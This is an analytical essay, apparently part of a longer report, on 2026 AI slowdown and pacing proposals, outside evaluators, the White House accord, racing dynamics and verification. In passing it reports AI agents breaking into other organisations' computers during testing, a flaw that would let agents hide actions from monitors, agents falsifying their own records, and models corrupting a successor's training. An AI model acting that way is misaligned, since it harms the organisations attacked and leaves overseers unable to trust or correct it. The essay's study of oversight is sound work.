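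In June Anthropic suggested a global mechanism for slowing or pausing AI development. The leading companies would have to take part and have a credible way to show that they had slowed. A company that promises to slow down only if everyone else does, does not have to change anything until everyone agrees. "I don't think it's a genuine call to slow down," Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, said in Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself*. He added that he thought Amodei wanted to continue at full speed.

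The scaling policy is also separate from the company's legal obligations. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic wrote another document, its Frontier Compliance Framework, to satisfy California's SB 53. He sees the framework as the submission for the law and the scaling policy as the one "for real". The state probably could not punish the company for weakening a voluntary policy that goes further than the law.

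### Mythos and the delayed training run

Anthropic slowed down in 2026 even though its policy no longer required it to. It probably gave up the most by holding back its Mythos model. According to Tech Trenches, a software blog sceptical of the company, Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had held the model back from February to June, and that this had probably used up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". Unlike a pause in training, the delay kept a finished product from most customers while rivals caught up.

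Anthropic cannot take all the credit for holding back Mythos, since the White House vetoed wider access in April. Mowshowitz says more generally that Anthropic sometimes makes real sacrifices to do the right thing, sometimes does not, and is sometimes forced to do it in ways that are hard to see. Holding back a model protects the public only if nobody else can get access to it, and an unauthorised group gained access to Mythos on the day Anthropic announced it.

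In November Amodei announced that Anthropic would start pretraining its next model in January instead of November, a delay of at least six weeks. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company wanted better protection against theft of its models and more time for alignment work, and that no security incident had prompted the delay. It had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security projects and was now moving more than 100 others, including some senior technical leaders. It had also found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems.

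Moving these employees may be a larger sacrifice than changing the date, because they cannot improve the next model's abilities while securing computers. Amodei called six weeks substantial in an industry where the leading American companies are often only a few months apart.

The AI Futures Project, a research group that models AI progress, estimates with its model that the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though its forecasters think this is slightly too low (Lifland 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). Anthropic's other research continues in the meantime, so the company can recover most of the lost time.

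A promise that looks smaller could have a larger effect. Anthropic said it would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model in research meant to make later models more capable. The same forecasters estimate that keeping this up throughout the period in which AI takes over AI research would delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. Anthropic has called the wait an experiment and has not committed to continuing it for that long.

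| Anthropic's step | Time the company gives up | Forecast delay |
|---|---|---|
| Later start to one pretraining run | At least 6 weeks, once | 2 to 3 days until dangerous capabilities |
| Waiting before using new models for capabilities research | 14 days for each model | About 2 weeks until AI research is fully automated, if Anthropic keeps waiting |

These estimates are medians from a model with wide uncertainty. They also measure only time, whereas Anthropic said it wanted the six weeks to improve security and alignment. If the extra work stops someone from stealing the next model, it could be worth far more than three days, but nobody outside Anthropic has measured that benefit. The forecast is still a good reason not to judge a slowdown by how long it lasts.

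### How much outside evaluators can see

Companies publish long reports about their own models' risks. In September, Amodei admitted the main weakness of these reports, which is that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Brittney Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*). He proposed giving outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's, and promised that Anthropic would do so whatever its rivals did.

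NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI* reports that evaluators could use Anthropic's offices, systems and internal risk assessments, and could publish what they found, with limited exceptions for confidentiality and security. Altman replied that OpenAI would "do the same", according to Reece's *Pacing the frontier* (2026).

Evaluators have since started work, but with less access than promised. Mowshowitz writes that the promise has "not entirely survived contact with reality". The innocent explanation he gives is that even companies with nothing shameful to hide have trade secrets, and that full access turns out to be expensive and annoying. In *AI #197* he describes what OpenAI offers as "at least some form of embedded evaluators".

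The fullest example of outside work at Anthropic, a METR study that ran from 12 August to 29 October, began before the promise. METR reported that the ability of Anthropic's AI systems on well-specified tasks was improving about twice as fast as before. Tech Trenches notes that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Readers therefore can't check much of the reasoning behind METR's conclusion. The conclusion also supported Amodei's case for slowing down, so the episode does not show whether Anthropic would let evaluators publish something embarrassing.

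There is better evidence on that point about OpenAI. In October METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, published weaknesses found during a pilot review of OpenAI's internal systems. Agents could have used one weakness to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI told the evaluators it had fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but that the evaluators had not verified the repairs. OpenAI let outsiders report an unflattering result, but the public still has to trust the company's account of the repairs.

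### How other developers compare

Anthropic and OpenAI made most of the promises that required a sacrifice. Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had fewer to break, so it is hard to compare the five companies on promises kept. It is fairer to compare how they reported similar failures in 2026, since any company risks embarrassment when it admits that its AI has broken into someone else's computers. KTVU lists four cases.

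| Developer | What its AI did during testing | Date of disclosure | How it came out |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Attacked Hugging Face | 21 July | Hugging Face had detected the intrusion a week earlier |
| Anthropic | Broke into three organisations | 30 July | Anthropic reviewed 141,000 test runs |
| Meta | Broke into one company | 5 August | Meta blamed a mistake in the setup of a test by an outside firm, Irregular |
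| Google | Broke into three companies in May | 18 September | The Wall Street Journal had asked about it |

Anthropic did best in this comparison because it searched its own records, although it did not publish the results until nine days after OpenAI's announcement had made such attacks front-page news. Google did worst because it reported the incidents about four months late and after a journalist's inquiry. xAI's absence from the list is little evidence about its safety, since a company that never searches its records will have few incidents to report.

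The commentator Mowshowitz ranks the companies' risk reports in a similar order. In his judgment, Anthropic and OpenAI, and sometimes Google, reveal alarming and rather embarrassing things in them. If the law required such reports, he expects that xAI and Meta could comply without revealing much. He adds that the other three could also game the requirement if they chose to.

In August, PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* contrasted OpenAI's slowdown with Meta's acceleration. If that contrast is right, Meta had not yet copied OpenAI's restraint, although the race-to-the-top argument predicts that it would.

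### What outsiders can check

Outsiders can confirm who owns OpenAI, what its tax filings contain and when a company releases a model, but they usually cannot confirm that a company has paused training, or why. Liu reports that some users suspected OpenAI of citing safety to explain away a training run that was going badly. A pause for either reason would look much the same from outside. OpenAI also decided for itself that its safeguards were good enough to resume in October.

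Anthropic's November delay has slightly better support. In its prospectus, the document a company must give investors before selling shares, Anthropic said on 26 October that it had recently delayed pretraining a new base model for more than a month to protect it from theft. It also warned that safety measures could slow the company down and reduce its revenue. Because a false statement in a prospectus can bring legal penalties, even Tech Trenches believes that Anthropic delayed something. But nobody outside the company saw the original date, so the only evidence for the length of the delay is Anthropic's own statement.

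The 14-day wait has even less support. Anthropic decides which work counts as capabilities research and which counts as safety research, and the two often overlap. An evaluator with good access could check the records of which projects used a new model. Tech Trenches complains that Amodei's essay does not say anyone will check or publish these records.

### Sacrifice, marketing or both

Amodei wrote in a November essay that Anthropic had often given up revenue or much of its lead to follow its mission. Tech Trenches describes the company's record as marketing, relying mainly on dates. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after the September essay on slowing down, and two more models ten days before it sold $81 billion of shares. The November essay came out 11 days after the shares began trading, and their price rose by about 7% that day.

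The dates are weaker evidence than they look. A company that releases models every few weeks will have a launch close to almost any essay. Tech Trenches acknowledges that index funds had to buy Anthropic's shares on the day the price rose, which may have contributed to the rise. The order of events also does not fit well with the idea that Anthropic announced the delay to help sell its shares. The company listed the delay as a risk to investors before the sale, and publicly presented it as an example of responsibility only afterwards.

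Anthropic's lobbying gives critics a better argument. In October, Politico reported on a draft federal bill the company had been promoting in Congress. The bill would have let only the Commerce Department ask a court to halt a model, and only over an imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. It would also have overridden state rules on disclosing risks and reporting incidents, possibly including parts of SB 53, which Anthropic had supported. After the draft became public, an Anthropic policy lead said the company would change the language on state law. Six weeks after the first report, Amodei wrote that federal law should be a minimum that states could exceed.

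The public proposal was therefore stricter than the one Anthropic had privately offered legislators. The difference matters more than the timing of an essay, because a law would still bind the company when restraint was no longer convenient.

A costly safety measure can also be good marketing. A reputation for safety helps Anthropic recruit researchers and win cautious customers, so it may recover some of what a delay costs. The delay still has value, and it is better if companies can profit from being careful. But a company that is careful because it is profitable may stop when care becomes more expensive. OpenAI removed its profit cap when keeping it would have cost the company billions of dollars, and Anthropic, facing close rivals, dropped its promise to pause alone.

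Both companies have accepted delays of days or weeks, and about four months for Mythos, while staying at the frontier. Neither has yet given up its place there for safety, which their original promises would have required in the worst case. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded an AI standards nonprofit, welcomed Anthropic's earlier, temporary changes of pace as a good first step. But he told Fortune (2026) that the world needs "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier", and that companies still seemed to lack serious controls to prevent another incident.

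## Whether a slowdown could be agreed, checked and put to use

By the end of November 2026, the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI had all spoken in favour of pacing, but their companies were still racing. The four leaders may have been sincere, since any company that slowed down alone could fall behind.

### Why careful developers might race anyway

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes this problem with a simple mathematical model in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a randomly assigned ability, c, and chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. That AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

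Two more numbers describe the competition. Enmity, e, is how much a team minds a rival's success. At 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The other number, μ, sets the range of ability, with each team's ability equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and μ. When μ is large, ability mostly decides the race, and teams gain little by skimping on safety.

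Suppose that no team knows its own ability or anyone else's, and that all n teams take the same precautions. Each has a 1/n chance of winning. If one team then reduces its safety by a small amount, ε, it has a gain and a loss:

- Its chance of winning rises by about ε/μ. Winning is worth s × e more to the team than losing, so it gains about ε × s × e / μ.
- If it wins, its AI is more likely to cause a disaster by ε. This costs the team about ε / n.

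Teams keep cutting precautions until the gain equals the loss, which happens at a safety level of s = μ / (e × n), where e is the enmity between teams and n is the number of teams. With five teams, an enmity of 1 and μ = 2, they settle at a safety level of 0.4, and the chance of disaster is 60%. If all five took full precautions, there would be no disaster, and each would still have a one in five chance of winning because the precautions would slow them equally. But a team that trusted the others to be careful could gain by being slightly less careful itself.

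The table gives the chance of disaster for μ = 2, calculated from the formulas that Armstrong and colleagues derive.

| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any team's ability | Each team knows only its own ability | Every team knows every team's ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More competitors usually increase the danger, because each is less likely to win and so has less to lose by making its AI riskier. The exception is when teams know only their own ability and ability matters a great deal. Then only weak teams cut their precautions, and a weak team rarely wins in a large field.

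Knowing the teams' abilities raises the danger because a team that knows it is weak can win only by taking risks, and a leader that knows a rival is close can't be careful without risking its lead. When everyone's ability is public and enmity is 1, the leader takes only as many precautions as its lead allows. A leader that is 0.3 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.3, which means a 70% chance of disaster. With a lead of 1 or more, it takes full precautions.

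The model assumes one finish line, one winner and no danger from the losers. This describes 2026 poorly, since AI agents from several companies broke into other organisations' computers that year although no company had won the race. The model also leaves out laws, reputations and the chance to punish a rival later. Its percentages therefore mean little by themselves, but the direction of the effects is still informative. In particular, a company that reveals its progress to build trust, in the hope of an agreement, may make the race more dangerous if none follows. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that secrecy, on the other hand, makes agreements harder to reach.

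### What makes cooperation more likely

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, asked when AI companies could escape this kind of race. They think developers are more likely to cooperate when:

- they trust one another;
- they all gain a lot if everyone cooperates;
- a developer loses little if it cooperates and its rivals don't;
- a developer gains little by cheating while its rivals cooperate;
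- they all lose a lot if nobody cooperates.

The last condition is easier to meet than it was in 2019, since the heads of several companies now say that an uncontrolled race could end in catastrophe. Trust is harder to establish. OpenAI complained in November that it was making important safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories followed comparable standards. Outside inspectors could help build trust, a short delay limits what a company loses if its rivals cheat, and legal penalties reduce what those rivals gain by cheating.

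Askell and colleagues also question how valuable being first is. A later company can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes, and the race may never produce a permanent winner. They therefore present their analysis as one of the more pessimistic cases, in which being first brings at least a moderate advantage. Recursive self-improvement would make that advantage much larger, because the leader's AI could build the next model before followers matched the last one.

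### Whether AI is speeding up its own development

In September 2026, Amodei wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was increasingly able to build the next generation. METR found that the rate of improvement at Anthropic had doubled, which fits this account. Claude now writes more than 80% of the code that Anthropic adds to its systems, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

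Google's statements about recursive self-improvement differ. Its product executive Logan Kilpatrick said in September that the company was seeing early signs of it. In October, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. AI wrote most of its production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, and the company's internal index of capability had risen at a steady rate. In an interview that The News International published on 29 November, the laboratory's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains.

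AI can write most of a company's code without making its research much faster. Suppose programming takes half of a team's time and AI makes it ten times as fast. The other half takes as long as before, so the project takes 55% of the original time, which makes the team about 1.8 times as fast. To speed the team up tenfold, AI would also have to choose experiments and interpret their results, and the team would need enough computers to run the experiments.

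The companies also have reasons to describe the evidence as a sign of rapid self-improvement, which supports Anthropic's case for slowing down and makes Google's products sound impressive. The evidence is good enough to conclude that AI substantially helps some developers, but not that self-improvement can run without people. Amodei agrees that present models can't build their successors alone, though he thinks they may be able to soon.

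### The first proposals and the White House accord

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. These tools would let a government slow AI down if it decided to.

In his September essay, Amodei took up the letter's phrase and proposed three steps. First, each frontier company would admit outside evaluators, as Anthropic promised to do. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. He wrote that the steps need not happen strictly in this order. He warned that some forms of coordination between companies are "legally challenging" and would need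 government support, presumably because competition law restricts agreements between rivals to hold back their products.

Altman agreed within hours. Musk also endorsed the idea, but Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that he thought research was unlikely to slow, and that companies could instead keep new capabilities from the public. That is a much weaker measure, because a company could keep using its unreleased models to build better ones while outsiders knew less about what it had.

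On 29 September, President Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* lists the six executives as the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia, and OpenAI's president. Microsoft's chief executive attended without signing. Each company agreed to monitor its models, assign an internal team to check the controls, work with an outside auditor or evaluator, and have an independent board committee oversee everything. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court.

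The signatories have since agreed to hire an outside auditor by 31 December and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. But Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord does not establish a common auditor or a single testing method. It also sets no limit on how fast anyone may improve a model. Under the accord the industry largely polices itself, and Karpf had asked after Amodei's first essay whether it should be allowed to.

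### Limits based on perplexity

OpenAI prefers to limit how capable AI becomes. On 22 November its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers agree not to pass certain levels of capability until they can understand and monitor AI better. He would define those levels partly by a measure called perplexity.

A language model predicts the next piece of a text, and perplexity measures how uncertain its predictions are. A model with a perplexity of 4 is, on average, as uncertain as someone guessing among four equally likely answers, so a lower figure is better. OpenAI publishes the logarithm of perplexity. According to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026), this logarithm fell on the company's main test from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4. At about 0.76, OpenAI's models began to solve open problems in mathematics. If these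 are natural logarithms, as is usual, the perplexities were about 2.7, 2.5 and 2.1.

Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at between 0.68 and 0.70, which would be a fall no larger than the one between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Perplexity could be a useful warning because it often improves smoothly, while abilities such as hacking can seem to appear suddenly.

Pachocki himself lists several weaknesses of the measure. Developers use different test texts and training data, so their figures are hard to compare. A model can also become more capable by reasoning at length before it answers, without improving its perplexity. Developers could therefore stay within an agreed limit and still build much stronger systems. OpenAI took its test texts from its own code, which outsiders don't have. A neutral body could write a secret test and run it on every company's models, but developers would then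 have a reason to make their models look less capable than they are.

By publishing its figures, OpenAI also gave competitors a clearer idea of its position. Pachocki thought shared standards were worth this disclosure. In the racing model, such information makes a race more dangerous unless it leads to an agreement. The Vanguard USA found no sign that another developer had accepted the proposal.

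On 30 November, in *People must remain in control of the future*, OpenAI set out two principles for shared standards. The first is to limit how much smarter than people superintelligence becomes, with limits that could change as safety methods and people's own abilities improve. The second is to require developers to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before they pass each new capability threshold. OpenAI wants the test at the first threshold to be whether people can still monitor the models, because monitoring has become harder as models improve. The statement gives no figure for that threshold and does not say who would set or enforce it.

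### A wait before each model builds the next

Amodei published his second essay a few hours earlier the same day. He proposes that Congress base a law on five principles, which would apply to companies at or near the frontier. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) describes them in detail.

1. Companies would have to assess a model's risks before training it and before using it internally, as well as before releasing it, and would have to disclose serious incidents.
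2. A government agency, or outsiders it had authorised, would test models and audit companies.
3. Independent evaluators would work inside each company.
4. A company would wait about 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to improve the next one, and the responsible agency could extend the wait.
5. Models that reached certain levels of capability would have to meet matching standards of safety and security.

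The authorities could stop a company from training, using or releasing a model that posed an unacceptable risk or failed to meet these standards. The fifth principle is close to OpenAI's second. The waiting period is more distinctive, because it limits how fast AI can improve itself without limiting how capable AI eventually becomes. Under OpenAI's thresholds, by contrast, a developer can go as fast as it likes until it reaches one.

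| Proposal | Who decides | Who checks | What happens on breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei, September | Companies first, then governments | Evaluators inside each company | Evaluators report it |
| White House accord (Hindustan Times) | Each company | Its own team, an outside auditor and a board committee | No legal penalty |
| OpenAI, November | Developers agree on standards, and society decides how far superintelligence may go | Not specified | Not specified |
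| Amodei, November (Mynavi News) | Congress and a government agency | Authorised testers and evaluators inside each company | Authorities can stop training, internal use or release |

Amodei's November plan is the only one of the four that would force a reluctant company to slow down. But Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, asks who would audit the risk reports and decide whether they were good enough. The major companies already test their models, and he does not see why requiring tests or audits would change their behaviour. Some critics want to go much further. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have proposed a bill to outlaw superintelligence permanently.

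### How Washington and Beijing responded

Two days after Amodei's September essay, Trump called efforts to make his administration slow AI down part of a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China overtake the United States, according to KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026). In China in November, he said his government opposed "any form of globalist regulation", though he also thought people had to watch the technology carefully, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

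David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, called Amodei's November plan regulatory capture. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprinted Axios column, quotes Sacks's argument that large laboratories can absorb the fixed costs of such rules, while businesses that build many small custom models cannot. This objection would be strong against a law that covered every model, but it is weaker against Amodei's plan, which covers only companies at or near the frontier. A badly drawn boundary could still include smaller firms. The column also notes that there were no new laws eleven weeks after the first essay.

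The Chinese government objected to a different part of the essay. Amodei had called for cooperation with China while also asking the US government to keep restricting China's access to advanced chips. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson said that fearmongering and confrontation would only disrupt global AI governance, and the state-run *Global Times* called the essay a "Cold War playbook". China's suspicion is understandable, because a slowdown that began while the United States was ahead and kept the chip restrictions would preserve the American lead. In Amodei's view, the United States can safely slow down only if those restrictions stay in place.

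At their September summit, Trump and Xi Jinping established a dialogue on the risks and benefits of superintelligence and agreed to create a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). Xi said that AI must always stay under human control. Before the summit, Trump said that he wanted to leave superintelligence "exactly where it is" and that China agreed, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026).

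Before the next meeting, in Shenzhen in November, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Afterwards he said the leaders had agreed that people must always take part in military decisions made with AI, though VOA notes that no written statement included this. None of these steps limits the pace of development in either country, but they might make a later agreement easier, because officials who have shared test methods and reported accidents to each other would know better whom to trust.

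### What a wait would do to American leads

The leading American companies are often only a few months apart, and Amodei thinks they are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, as Freedom Bunker reports. A company that waited 90 days alone could therefore lose first place. If the law made all American companies wait, none would lose ground to another, but they could still lose ground to China. Four waits of 90 days would seem to use up even a 12-month lead.

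The wait would delay research by less than its full length, because research would continue with people and older models. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the newest model lets researchers work at twice their normal speed and its predecessor at one and a half times. During a three-month wait, they would do 4.5 months' worth of ordinary work instead of 6. They would then need about three weeks with the new model to make up the difference. But if the newest model made them ten times as fast and its predecessor only three times, they would lose about nine weeks.

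The wait would therefore slow progress only a little while AI helps researchers moderately, but much more if each generation greatly speeds up the next. Amodei intends this effect when he compares the wait to a control rod, which keeps a nuclear reaction from running out of control. But a lead over China would also be most valuable when AI is improving fast, so a government would be most tempted to suspend the rule when it was most needed.

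The effect of a slowdown on the American lead also depends on how China keeps up. American security agencies accuse Chinese developers of extracting abilities from American models by training on their answers, a method called distillation. China's commerce ministry calls the accusation groundless. If Chinese progress does depend on American models, a slowdown in the United States would also slow China, and the lead would shrink by less than the length of the slowdown. But KPBS notes that Chinese models are already as capable as American ones by some measures, in which case the United States may have little lead to lose. Mowshowitz thinks the American lead is larger than Amodei believes, and that there are ways to manage the risk from China.

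### What inspectors could check

An agreement to slow down is worth little to a company or country that can't tell whether others are keeping it. Some kinds of slowdown are much easier to check than others.

A very large training run is the easiest part of AI development to detect from outside. A chip such as Nvidia's H100 can do roughly 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second during training. To complete 10^27 operations in 90 days, a developer would need more than 300,000 such chips. With cooling, these would draw several hundred megawatts. Satellite images and power company records can reveal a building that uses that much power, but not whether its chips are being used to train a new model or answer customers' questions. A developer could also divide the work among several smaller sites. For these reasons, MIRI's proposed halt would put chips in monitored facilities.

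A waiting period is harder to verify because it forbids only one use of the model, while allowing the data centres, the chips and the model itself. Someone therefore has to check how the model is used. Evaluators inside a company could do this by comparing its records of who used the new model with its list of research projects, and by interviewing the researchers. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes Amodei's claim that such evaluators can check a company's practices "at the level of nuts and bolts". He considers them the key to verifying any promise about pace, and compares them to the government supervisors who sometimes work inside banks.

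The comparison with banks is encouraging, but a bank's supervisors work for the state and can punish the bank, while the auditors under the White House accord will work for companies that hire them. Evaluators also need reliable records, and in July OpenAI's agents developed a way to falsify their own. A careful evaluator would want copies that neither the company's staff nor its AI systems could change.

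The rule would also need precise definitions. Anthropic's 14-day wait begins when a model finishes training. A company could evade a similar law by using an unfinished version for research and delaying the declaration that training is complete. The law would have to cover unfinished versions and specify how much stronger a model must be before the wait applies.

The United States and China can do hardly any of this checking on each other yet. Neither government has agreed to let the other's inspectors into its laboratories, and the incident channel depends on each side reporting its own accidents. A mild agreement to slow down may therefore be harder for them to verify than a strict one. Inspectors can count chips and look for large training runs without learning much about the models, but they would have to see some of a developer's most valuable secrets to confirm that it is waiting before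 it uses a model for research.

### What the extra time would buy

In September, Amodei wrote that an "extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used the time to improve alignment. He thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because the models of the time could not deceive people or act coherently on their own, so researchers would have learned little about alignment by studying them. Current models misbehave in complicated ways that researchers can study.

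This is a good argument for slowing down now instead of earlier, but it does not show how much safer an extra year would make AI. In the simplified model from the section on acceptable risk, people who care only about those alive today, and who face a 20% risk from launching superintelligence, would find a year's delay worthwhile if it removed more than a tenth of that risk. If the risk were 10%, the delay would have to remove almost a quarter of it. Someone who also counts future generations would accept a delay that reduced the risk by much less.

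Nobody has measured how quickly extra time reduces the risk. The pauses of 2026 led to thousands of security repairs, which is evidence that developers can use time well. But repairing software is familiar work, and it may be weak evidence of how quickly researchers could learn to align a superintelligence. More time would help least with problems that appear only in models nobody has built.

The proposed wait would probably not provide a year's delay by itself. If each generation of models lost nine weeks, developers would have to build about six generations before the delays added up to a year, and at three weeks they would have to build more than sixteen. Most of the extra year or two would have to come from an agency's powers to extend the waits or to stop companies from continuing until they met the safety standards.

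Even if the wait added little total delay, it could be useful because people would have time to study each model before it influenced the next. Cotra fears that a model with hidden aims might try to pass them on by corrupting its successor's training. Ninety days of tests would give researchers a chance to find those aims first, and they would be most likely to succeed if they could examine the model's internals as well as its behaviour.

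Bostrom warns that the time could also be used badly. If chip factories kept working while developers paused, developers would have far more computing power when they resumed, and AI might improve more suddenly than it would have without the pause. Careful companies might also stop while careless ones carried on in secret. A short wait after each model reduces the first danger because development never stops completely and developers never all restart at once. It does not reduce the second, which depends on whether inspectors can find the companies that cheat.
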